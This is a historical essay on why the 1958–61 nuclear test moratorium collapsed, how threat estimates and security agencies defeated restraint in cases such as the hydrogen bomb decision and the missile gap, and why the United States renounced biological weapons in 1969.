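In June Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and would accept no more than three inspections a year. After returning, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the problem now was how to end the talks in a way that made the Soviets seem responsible. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent need for tests, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked that finding. Kennedy ordered preparations for tests to be held no earlier than 1962.

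### The Soviet decision of summer 1961

Khrushchev moved first to end the moratorium. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that on 10 July he called his weapon designers to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the most senior, replied that more tests were unnecessary. *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, records that no one else objected openly. Khrushchev told Sakharov to leave politics to those who understood it, and took up a proposal from the meeting for a 100-megaton bomb.

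Sixteen days later Khrushchev received McCloy, by then Kennedy's disarmament adviser. According to the Soviet account, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Khrushchev said he was under strong pressure from designers who had accumulated inventions and wanted to try them. He said the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure, but that he had resisted it "for the time being". He did not mention what he had told the designers on 10 July.

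Washington had no warning of the date. A US intelligence estimate of 7 September, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), tentatively dated Khrushchev's decision to late July, more than two weeks after the Kremlin meeting. It also concluded that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. The moratorium did not forbid the Soviets from preparing to resume testing.

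The estimate attributed the Soviet decision to resume testing to weapons development needs, and its timing to the Berlin crisis. Soviet weapon designers needed tests to develop missile defenses, lighter warheads and bombs that used less nuclear material, and those needs had grown with each year of the halt. In Berlin, Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and so end the occupation rights on which the Western presence in West Berlin rested. The West responded with military preparations, and several Soviet shows of force had failed to change its position.

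Soviet weakness in missiles also mattered. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but the gap favored the United States. The Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles but deployed hardly any. The United States also had many times more nuclear weapons, a good number of them close to Soviet borders. Wellerstein argues that this imbalance made Khrushchev desperate to look tough.

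Khrushchev gave a different account to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who visited Moscow a few days after the first explosion. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he said that Western threats over Berlin had left him no choice, and that the Soviets had held less than a third as many tests as the Western powers. The next day, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he added that France had gone on testing and that Western controls amounted to spying. He also falsely claimed to be ahead in the means of delivering weapons, and said that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons.

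### The tests of 1961 and 1962

Moscow announced the end of its testing halt on 30 August, two days before nonaligned governments opened a conference in Belgrade that would probably have condemned new tests. Time magazine reported that the first explosion came 49 hours after the announcement was broadcast. American analysts put its yield at about 150 kilotons. By 5 September the Soviets had held three tests. On 30 October they exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 3,300 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Sakharov had replaced uranium in the bomb with lead, which halved its designed yield and reduced its fallout. Wellerstein estimates that this explosion accounts for about a tenth of the yield of all nuclear tests ever held.

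Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume after the third Soviet explosion. He wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the device the AEC had ready on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons. According to McDonnell, scientists learned little from the series because they had prepared it in a hurry with too few instruments. American atmospheric tests, which needed more preparation and a harder political decision, began on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets had resumed testing. The two countries conducted more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

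The Soviet head start did not overturn the military balance. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, though they thought it could lose it in two or three years unless it also tested in the atmosphere. In April 1962 State Department and intelligence analysts thought a Soviet breakthrough unlikely.

### Why the moratorium ended

McDonnell attributes the collapse to three changes: Americans came to fear that Soviet cheating would end their lead, leaders on both sides gave up long-term aims for short-term propaganda, and cheating came to look easy. He considers the last arguably the most important. It explains why the halt never became a treaty. The new seismic data led the Americans to demand more inspections, which the Soviets would not allow.

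The dispute over verification explains the Soviet decision to resume testing less well. Khrushchev tested openly, on a scale that any monitoring system would have detected, and suspicion that the Americans were cheating was not his reason for resuming. The dispute alone would not have led him to test in September 1961, though better seismology might have produced a treaty by 1960, and a treaty would have been harder to leave than a moratorium.

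The Soviet lag in warhead design gave Khrushchev a lasting reason to test, but the lag already existed when he proposed the halt in 1958. Three years without tests had made that reason more pressing, because designers in both countries kept working on paper and had a growing number of ideas they wanted to try. Khrushchev's claim that soldiers and scientists forced him to resume testing is partly self-serving, because at the Kremlin meeting he himself pushed for tests and silenced the only designer who openly objected.

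The Berlin crisis best explains why Khrushchev resumed testing when he did. He was confronting a stronger opponent and wanted to show strength. Nuclear tests let him do so and also met his weapons designers' needs. The main drawback was foreign disapproval, which he accepted, telling McCloy that the defense of the country mattered more to him than public opinion. French testing gave him a useful argument for resuming, but the US estimate of his motives does not mention it.

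The United States was also moving toward leaving the moratorium. In early August, before the Soviet announcement, Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country should resume testing "fairly soon" and that the difficulty was the United Nations. If Khrushchev had waited, the Americans might well have tested in 1962. By the summer of 1961 each government expected the other to leave and mainly wanted to avoid the blame, so neither had much left to lose by going first.

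### The treaty of 1963

The new tests and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived interest in a ban. Kennedy also wanted one to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised that even a complete ban would probably favor the United States, which was ahead in small, powerful warheads. Inspections were again the obstacle. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the Soviet Union.

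In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev praised, and the three governments agreed to talks in Moscow on a narrower treaty. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed underground testing. This was close to what McCone had wanted in 1959. Each side could detect violations with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

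The treaty also restricted the weapons laboratories much less. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States superior. They accepted the treaty once the White House agreed to their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three signatories and most of the fallout that had prompted the talks. It did little to slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years.

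### The halt in testing since the 1990s

The major powers stopped testing again as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union announced its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year all five, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The United States and China did not ratify it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty had not entered into force by late 2025. The halt was therefore hardly stronger in law than the one of 1958, but it lasted far longer, despite tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea from 2006 to 2017.

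One difference was that tests had become easier to detect. Burr and Montford write that by 2003 monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, whereas in 1959 it was disputed whether the threshold for underground tests was five or 20 kilotons. The laboratories also needed test explosions less, because they could maintain existing warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. For many years there was also no confrontation like the one over Berlin to make a display of strength attractive.

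The leading nuclear power also had something to lose from testing. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed explosive tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. Killian had made much the same argument to Eisenhower. This argument appeals less to a country that is behind, as the Soviet Union was in 1961 and as China may be now, having tested far less than the United States or Russia.

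In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some read the order as a return to explosive testing, while others thought it concerned missiles and other delivery systems. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up.

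Eleven months later the argument about hidden tests had returned, this time about China rather than the Soviet Union. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The blast imitated a decoupled explosion, the method of hiding tests that Latter described in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing this way. In October the Trump administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

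## How threat estimates and security agencies defeat proposals for restraint

In 1961, fear of what a rival might be doing in secret pushed Kennedy's advisers toward new nuclear tests. Such fear can defeat restraint inside a government before the rival has done anything. It usually starts with thin evidence, because a closed state reveals little about its weapons, and analysts who cannot count them estimate how many it could build. An analyst who misses a real threat may share the blame for a defeat, whereas one who overstates a threat mostly wastes money and can always claim that the response scared the rival off.

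The estimate then goes to the air force that will fly a new bomber, the laboratory that will design its bomb and the companies that will build both, all of which gain from a high estimate. They also employ many of the people who know enough to question it. People who spend a career on a weapon tend to believe in it, so they can favor a high estimate without being dishonest. Secrecy keeps most outside critics from seeing the evidence. The final decision belongs to a leader who will be blamed if the rival gets ahead but will get little credit for avoiding an arms race.

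### Securitization: threats that suspend ordinary politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the political side of this process in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, an issue becomes "securitized" when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies exceptional measures. These might include secrecy, emergency spending or a decision without public debate. The claim alone is a "securitizing move", which fails if the audience rejects it. Once the audience accepts it, anyone who objects on grounds of cost or morality seems to be putting a lesser concern ahead of survival.

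The theory deliberately leaves open whether the threat is real, so it can explain how an argument won but not whether the argument was sound. It also allows for threats so lasting that governments build permanent institutions around them and exceptional treatment becomes routine. Nuclear weapons had reached that stage in the United States by 1949. Officials who wanted a bigger bomb had to persuade only the president and a few of his advisers, because secrecy rules already excluded everyone else.

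### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because American and British scientists feared that Germany would get one first. According to Houghton, whose dissertation covers early atomic intelligence, Americans believed the German project was well ahead of theirs until their intelligence officers found otherwise in 1944. Some of the best evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a US unit that followed the Allied armies and searched for German laboratories and scientists. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the unit found German papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the unit's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, as saying the papers proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

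In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat explains why he left the Manhattan Project. He was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up their bomb program, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

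Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, both before he left and long afterward. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He could not raise the matter with them when he left. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

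In early 1945 Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's cyclotron group, called a meeting to discuss why the scientists were still building the bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* (1982) records his recollection that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him the meeting would get him into trouble with army intelligence. About 20 people came anyway, including Oppenheimer, who dominated the discussion and pointed out that the United Nations would soon hold its founding conference. The group concluded that it should finish and demonstrate the bomb first, because otherwise governments would design the peace without knowing about it and the military might keep it secret afterward. Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization". He also said the scientists did not learn how little the Germans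 had achieved until the end of the war, so the Strasbourg evidence had apparently not reached everyone whose work it affected.

The German threat had justified starting the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after that threat disappeared because the project had by then acquired other purposes. This is better evidence that projects continue after their original reason is gone than that agencies defeat proposals for restraint. The war with Japan was still going on, and neither Rotblat nor Wilson's group proposed stopping to anyone with the power to agree to it.

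### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

Four years later, scientists did put such a proposal to the government. On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five members, urged his colleagues to develop a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion in hydrogen fuel. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer.

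The committee's report recommended producing more bomb material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but none of the eight members present supported a high-priority program to build a hydrogen bomb. They gave the program a better than even chance of success within five years, and warned that the bomb's power was limited only by the difficulty of delivering it. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because they expected it to kill civilians on so large a scale that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and thought the United States could respond effectively with its existing atomic bombs if the Soviets did.

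The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed a conditional limit, under which the United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to build hydrogen bombs. They argued that even without inspectors, instruments would probably detect the test explosion that any country building the bomb would eventually need. The Atomic Energy Commission voted 3–2 against developing the bomb.

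Advocates of the bomb argued from what the Soviets might do. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reasoned that the Soviets had the skill to build it, might have started years earlier, and as atheists were unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. If the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could therefore become the only country to have it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called that outcome "intolerable". After listing the weapon's military advantages, they wrote that these "decisively outweigh" the social, psychological and moral objections. This is close to a textbook securitizing move, though the chiefs made it in a top secret paper.

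Senator Brien McMahon answered the committee in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He asked why the committee singled out the hydrogen bomb for objection if it added so little to the existing arsenal. By his count, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to devastate the area that one hydrogen bomb might. He rejected the Fermi–Rabi pledge as a promise on paper, since small reactors producing the tritium for such bombs would be hard to find. He doubted that distant instruments could identify a hydrogen explosion, and saw little use in a warning that arrived when the United States was already far behind. He also wrote that he did not know how the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos would occupy itself after a few years without this work.

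McMahon's best evidence was that the first Soviet atomic bomb had recently come three years earlier than American and British intelligence expected. He argued that advisers who again expected a long wait were being complacent. Besides showing what Moscow could build, the Soviet test discredited predictions of slow Soviet progress in general, just when the case for restraint relied on one.

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Secrecy was so strict that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. The General Advisory Committee obeyed the rules and did not lobby, while the hydrogen bomb's supporters pressed their case at the Pentagon and in Congress. Truman appointed three officials to advise him, but Defense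 Secretary Louis Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper straight to the president. By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the paper "made good sense". He wanted to act before growing press coverage forced him to.

On 31 January the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and said there was no choice. That day he announced that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman had complained of being "blitzed" into the decision by the military, but finds little sign that he doubted what he would decide.

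### What the Fuchs case changed

Four days before Truman's announcement, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, signed a confession in London that he had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, counts the news among the setbacks that made Truman feel he had to look tough. Bundy thinks it came too late to matter, and the dates support him, because Truman already favored the hydrogen bomb eight days before Fuchs signed.

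The case had more influence on Truman's second order, in March, for an all-out program. After the confession, Generals Herbert Loper and Kenneth Nichols wrote a damage report concluding that the Soviet nuclear stockpile might equal or exceed the American one and that the Soviets might already have a hydrogen bomb, according to WordDisk's *Herbert Loper*. By later estimates, the Soviet Union then had a handful of atomic bombs at most, and the United States had well over a hundred. But their report helped persuade the Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary and finally Truman.

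Most of what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb was wrong. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's order, new calculations showed that the existing design would need far more tritium than its chief advocate, Edward Teller, had assumed, and that the reaction would probably die out even if it started. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that scientists could have done these calculations before Truman decided. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not produce a workable design until 1951. It used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952.

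Advocates of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviets were working on one. The Soviets first tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and tested a design comparable to the American one in 1955. But the danger of waiting was smaller than the advocates claimed. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who concluded that the United States could have waited until the 1953 test and still matched the Soviets in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepts this as a technical argument but thinks no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Fear of blame could therefore have decided the matter even if everyone involved in the decision had agreed with York.

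Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice from the options he was given, but those options were too narrow. Nobody developed the Fermi–Rabi idea into a proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests. Such a ban would have allowed research to continue and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. McMahon mentioned the idea in his letter to Truman, but only to dismiss it. Stalin might well have refused a test ban, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. Oppenheimer and the university president James Conant, who both favored unconditional renunciation, never gave Secretary of State Dean Acheson a solid reason to expect the Soviets to follow the American example.

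Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him in the 1954 hearings that ended his access to nuclear secrets. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, set that charge aside. But he also held that advisers on such questions should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive capabilities, which would disqualify anyone who favored restraint.

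### The bomber and missile gaps

Forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles in the following decade are easier to check because aircraft and satellites eventually photographed the bases. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet crews apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once. American analysts later forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 of them by 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200.

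The fear then shifted to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each intelligence service had forecast a year earlier:

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Air Force forecast | CIA forecast | Army and Navy forecast | Later US estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 10–25 |
| Mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | About 100 |

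The 1961 figure in the last column comes from that September's National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian). The estimate attributes its "sharp downward revision" to new information, much of it from the first photographic reconnaissance satellites. Even the new range was probably too high. In April 1960, a group of military and civilian analysts had already reported that it could confirm only one operational ICBM site, although the official estimate at the time projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year.

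The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But institutional interest does not fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast for 1961 was still at least six times too high. Soviet secrecy left analysts with little to count, while Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles. His boasts helped the American officials and companies that wanted more weapons.

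American secrecy also helped the error persist. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex". The September 1961 estimate removed the original reason for alarm, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The correction may have held the number down, since the Air Force had wanted at least twice as many, but as with the bomb in 1944, it did not end the program.

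### Underestimates and successful restraint

Intelligence services have also underestimated threats. The first Soviet atomic bomb came, by Houghton's count, almost four years sooner than expected. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that most official US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Analysts may have overcorrected for their overestimates during the missile gap, just as McMahon wanted them to overcorrect for underestimating Soviet progress on the atomic bomb.

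Some secret programs were real. Sakharov joined Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, before Truman had considered whether to build one, and Bundy found no sign that Moscow ever hesitated. So a worst-case estimate may be right about a rival's intentions but exaggerate how soon it will succeed or how much harm a delay would do. York's argument about 1953 concerns only that delay, and it holds even though the Soviets were racing.

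Advisers who favored restraint sometimes won, as Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, did with the 1958 halt to nuclear testing. Killian worked in the White House, which gave him better access than Oppenheimer's committee had in 1949, when it advised a divided commission. He could also present a halt as a way to keep the American lead. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee hoped instead that restraint would set an example, which left Truman without an answer if the Soviets ignored it. Eisenhower, a former supreme commander in Europe, was also harder to accuse of weakness than Truman, whose critics already blamed him for the communist victory in China.

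Public alarm has mattered most where a weapon threatened the people it was supposed to protect. Citizens didn't need classified information to worry about fallout from nuclear tests. In the late 1960s, residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to plans to put nuclear-armed interceptor missiles close to their homes, and Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities. The agencies still kept part of what they wanted, because the program survived at missile bases, much as the weapons laboratories had kept underground testing after the 1963 test ban.

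Timing also affected the outcome. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the Second World War, urged Acheson to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, arguing that the test would end the last chance to prevent such weapons. Acheson would not try to stop a program that by then had working physics and strong political support. Nobody took Bush's proposal to Truman. Truman rejected a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election because he thought a delay would let politics interfere with national security.

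## Biological weapons: why the United States gave them up and the Soviet Union did not

In 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it and the Soviets might be building one. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons even though the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them and American intelligence could not tell what the Soviets had. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that followed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

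Biological weapons infect people, animals or crops with agents such as bacteria and viruses. Governments usually group them with toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

### The American program in 1969

The US program dated from the Second World War. By 1969 the Army had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of a National Security Council meeting at which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the program. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and about 80 percent of the effort went into research, development and testing. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days. Wheeler measured the stockpile in pounds rather than tons, because the agents decayed and the Army counted on making more if war came.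 Weapons against crops were an exception. According to a summary by the council's staff, replenishing the stock of wheat rust, a plant disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

The Army had tested its methods widely, sometimes on Americans without their knowledge. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) cites an account of testers releasing harmless substitute agents from light bulbs dropped in the New York subway and from briefcase sprayers at Washington National Airport. In Utah, vaccinated Seventh-day Adventist soldiers who had volunteered sat among cages of animals while the bacteria that cause Q fever, a debilitating disease, blew over them.

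Most of this was still secret in 1969, and public anger centered on chemicals. US forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. On 30 April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy because he expected the criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review, the first in more than 15 years, on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59).

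### The positions in the review

The review narrowed the options on biological weapons to four. By the time Kissinger sent them to Nixon, every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth.

| Option | What the United States would keep |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lethal and incapacitating weapons |
| 2 | Incapacitating weapons only |
| 3 | Research for both offense and defense, but no weapons |
| 4 | Research for defense only |

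Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy argued the Joint Chiefs' case on 30 October, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He said that if a treaty sharply cut nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal without one of its own. He also wanted incapacitating agents for attacks on islands. One such agent would cause, within two to four days, a high fever lasting a week or ten days. Vannoy acknowledged that it would kill some people, possibly children, the elderly and the sick. Kissinger later remarked that the existing agents were "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

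Kissinger asked why the country would need germs if it was already using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy said the population could be prepared.

Opponents of the weapons argued that they acted too slowly. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, estimated that an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and that an American reply would take two more. The National Security Council staff concluded that retaliation in kind would come too late to serve any military purpose. They also thought the effects were hard to predict or confine, and that biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Incapacitating agents might help only against an unprepared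 enemy that could not escalate, which in practice meant a poor country. Most governments, including many American allies, would consider such an attack illegal.

The State Department opposed the Joint Chiefs for these reasons and because a defensive program would leave it freer to negotiate. Ronald Spiers, who handled the subject there, could imagine the United States using biological weapons first in some circumstances, almost as a strategic weapon. But he thought it would also be using nuclear weapons in those circumstances.

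Laird also wanted to keep chemical weapons, which he considered a necessary deterrent, and he feared that public disgust at germ warfare would end both programs. He told Kissinger that biological research could be defended in public but that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". In the meeting with Nixon he complained that officials had lumped chemical and biological weapons together. The most powerful civilian in the Pentagon was arguing for restraint, partly to protect a weapon he valued more, whereas Truman's defense secretary had not advised restraint in 1950.

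The scientists reached their view before the agencies did. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that summer that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying materials for it and destroy its stocks. DuBridge endorsed the recommendation and forwarded it to Kissinger in October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, also sent him studies of the weapons' risks and limited usefulness.

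Meselson's most original argument was that the United States, by perfecting a cheap weapon of mass killing, would be doing expensive research for states and groups that could not otherwise threaten it. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few governments could afford. The interagency paper did not list this argument among those against a lethal capability, although officials accepted the premise. When Kissinger asked the review group whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone agreed that it could.

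### Deciding without knowing what the Soviets had

The CIA's representative told the review group that the agency had no information on Soviet plans and that its evidence was ambiguous at best. It knew of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones. Kissinger mentioned a Czech chemist who had reported a major effort, but could not say whether it involved chemicals or germs. Vannoy added that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether a country could produce the weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought this was a reason for the United States to keep its own.

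Similar ignorance had helped advocates of the hydrogen bomb, because nobody could rule out a Soviet lead. It had less effect in 1969 because a Soviet lead in biological weapons would have made less difference. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons whether or not it had biological weapons of its own. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled him saying that if somebody used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em". In the earlier model, this means the payoff from restraining alone was not much worse than that from racing.

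The program also had few defenders because it was small and neither the Air Force nor the Navy had built its role around biological weapons, the way the Air Force had around bombers and missiles. Kissinger told the review group that high-level interest in a weapon sometimes raised its priority, and he regarded official neglect of biological weapons as "a form of tacit arms control".

When Nixon met the National Security Council on 18 November, Wheeler first asked to keep the stockpile and the option to produce more. After DuBridge spoke, Wheeler conceded that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive research program. So Nixon did not have to overrule determined military opposition. The case would be stronger evidence of a president's power to restrain the Joint Chiefs if they had fought for biological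 weapons as hard as they had for nuclear testing.

### The decision of 25 November 1969

A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defense. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He presented the decision as an example to other countries but did not make it conditional on their actions. The government would continue to monitor foreign programs.

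The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) turned the announcement into orders. One clause allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defense required it. Officials had struggled throughout the review to separate defensive research from offensive research. The Joint Chiefs said that nobody could test a mask or a vaccine without knowing what an attacker might use. Other officials proposed prohibiting engineering and preparation for mass production, which a defender would not need. The compromise made technical sense, but it meant that a foreign government looking at an American laboratory might not be able to tell defense from offense.

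Toxins come from living organisms but do not reproduce, so DuBridge and others thought they belonged with chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept. The Army held 23,000 cartridges loaded with botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, which causes severe but usually temporary illness. According to Wampler, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins by any method, while the Pentagon's civilian leaders leaned toward research on making them synthetically, which nobody could yet do in useful amounts. In February 1970 Nixon rejected both positions and renounced toxin weapons however they were made. If he had not, the United States could have kept stocking a poison made by bacteria while claiming to have given up germ warfare.

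Laird then planned to cut the biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. This made the decision harder to reverse. Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, which appear in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, were based on the assumption that the plant would stay ready and that the country could quickly make agents if it had to. The Joint Chiefs expected a restart without the plant to take two or three years. During the test moratorium, by contrast, the weapons laboratories had stayed open and kept designing bombs that they wanted to test.

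Nixon also saw a political advantage. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. People who opposed Nixon on Vietnam praised him, and he gave up little that his commanders expected to use.

### Were the weapons useless?

The record indicates that American biological weapons worked, although people often explain the renunciation by saying that they did not. In 1965, near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, American aircraft sprayed the agents of Q fever and tularemia upwind of vessels carrying caged monkeys. In 1968 the military tested staphylococcal enterotoxin at Eniwetok Atoll. It calculated in its report that, under similar conditions, a single aircraft-mounted weapon could cover 2,400 square kilometers and cause casualties among 30 percent of the unprotected people exposed. *Biological warfare*, a review in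 Issues in Science and Technology, says that Nixon ended the program just when it "had finally reached fruition".

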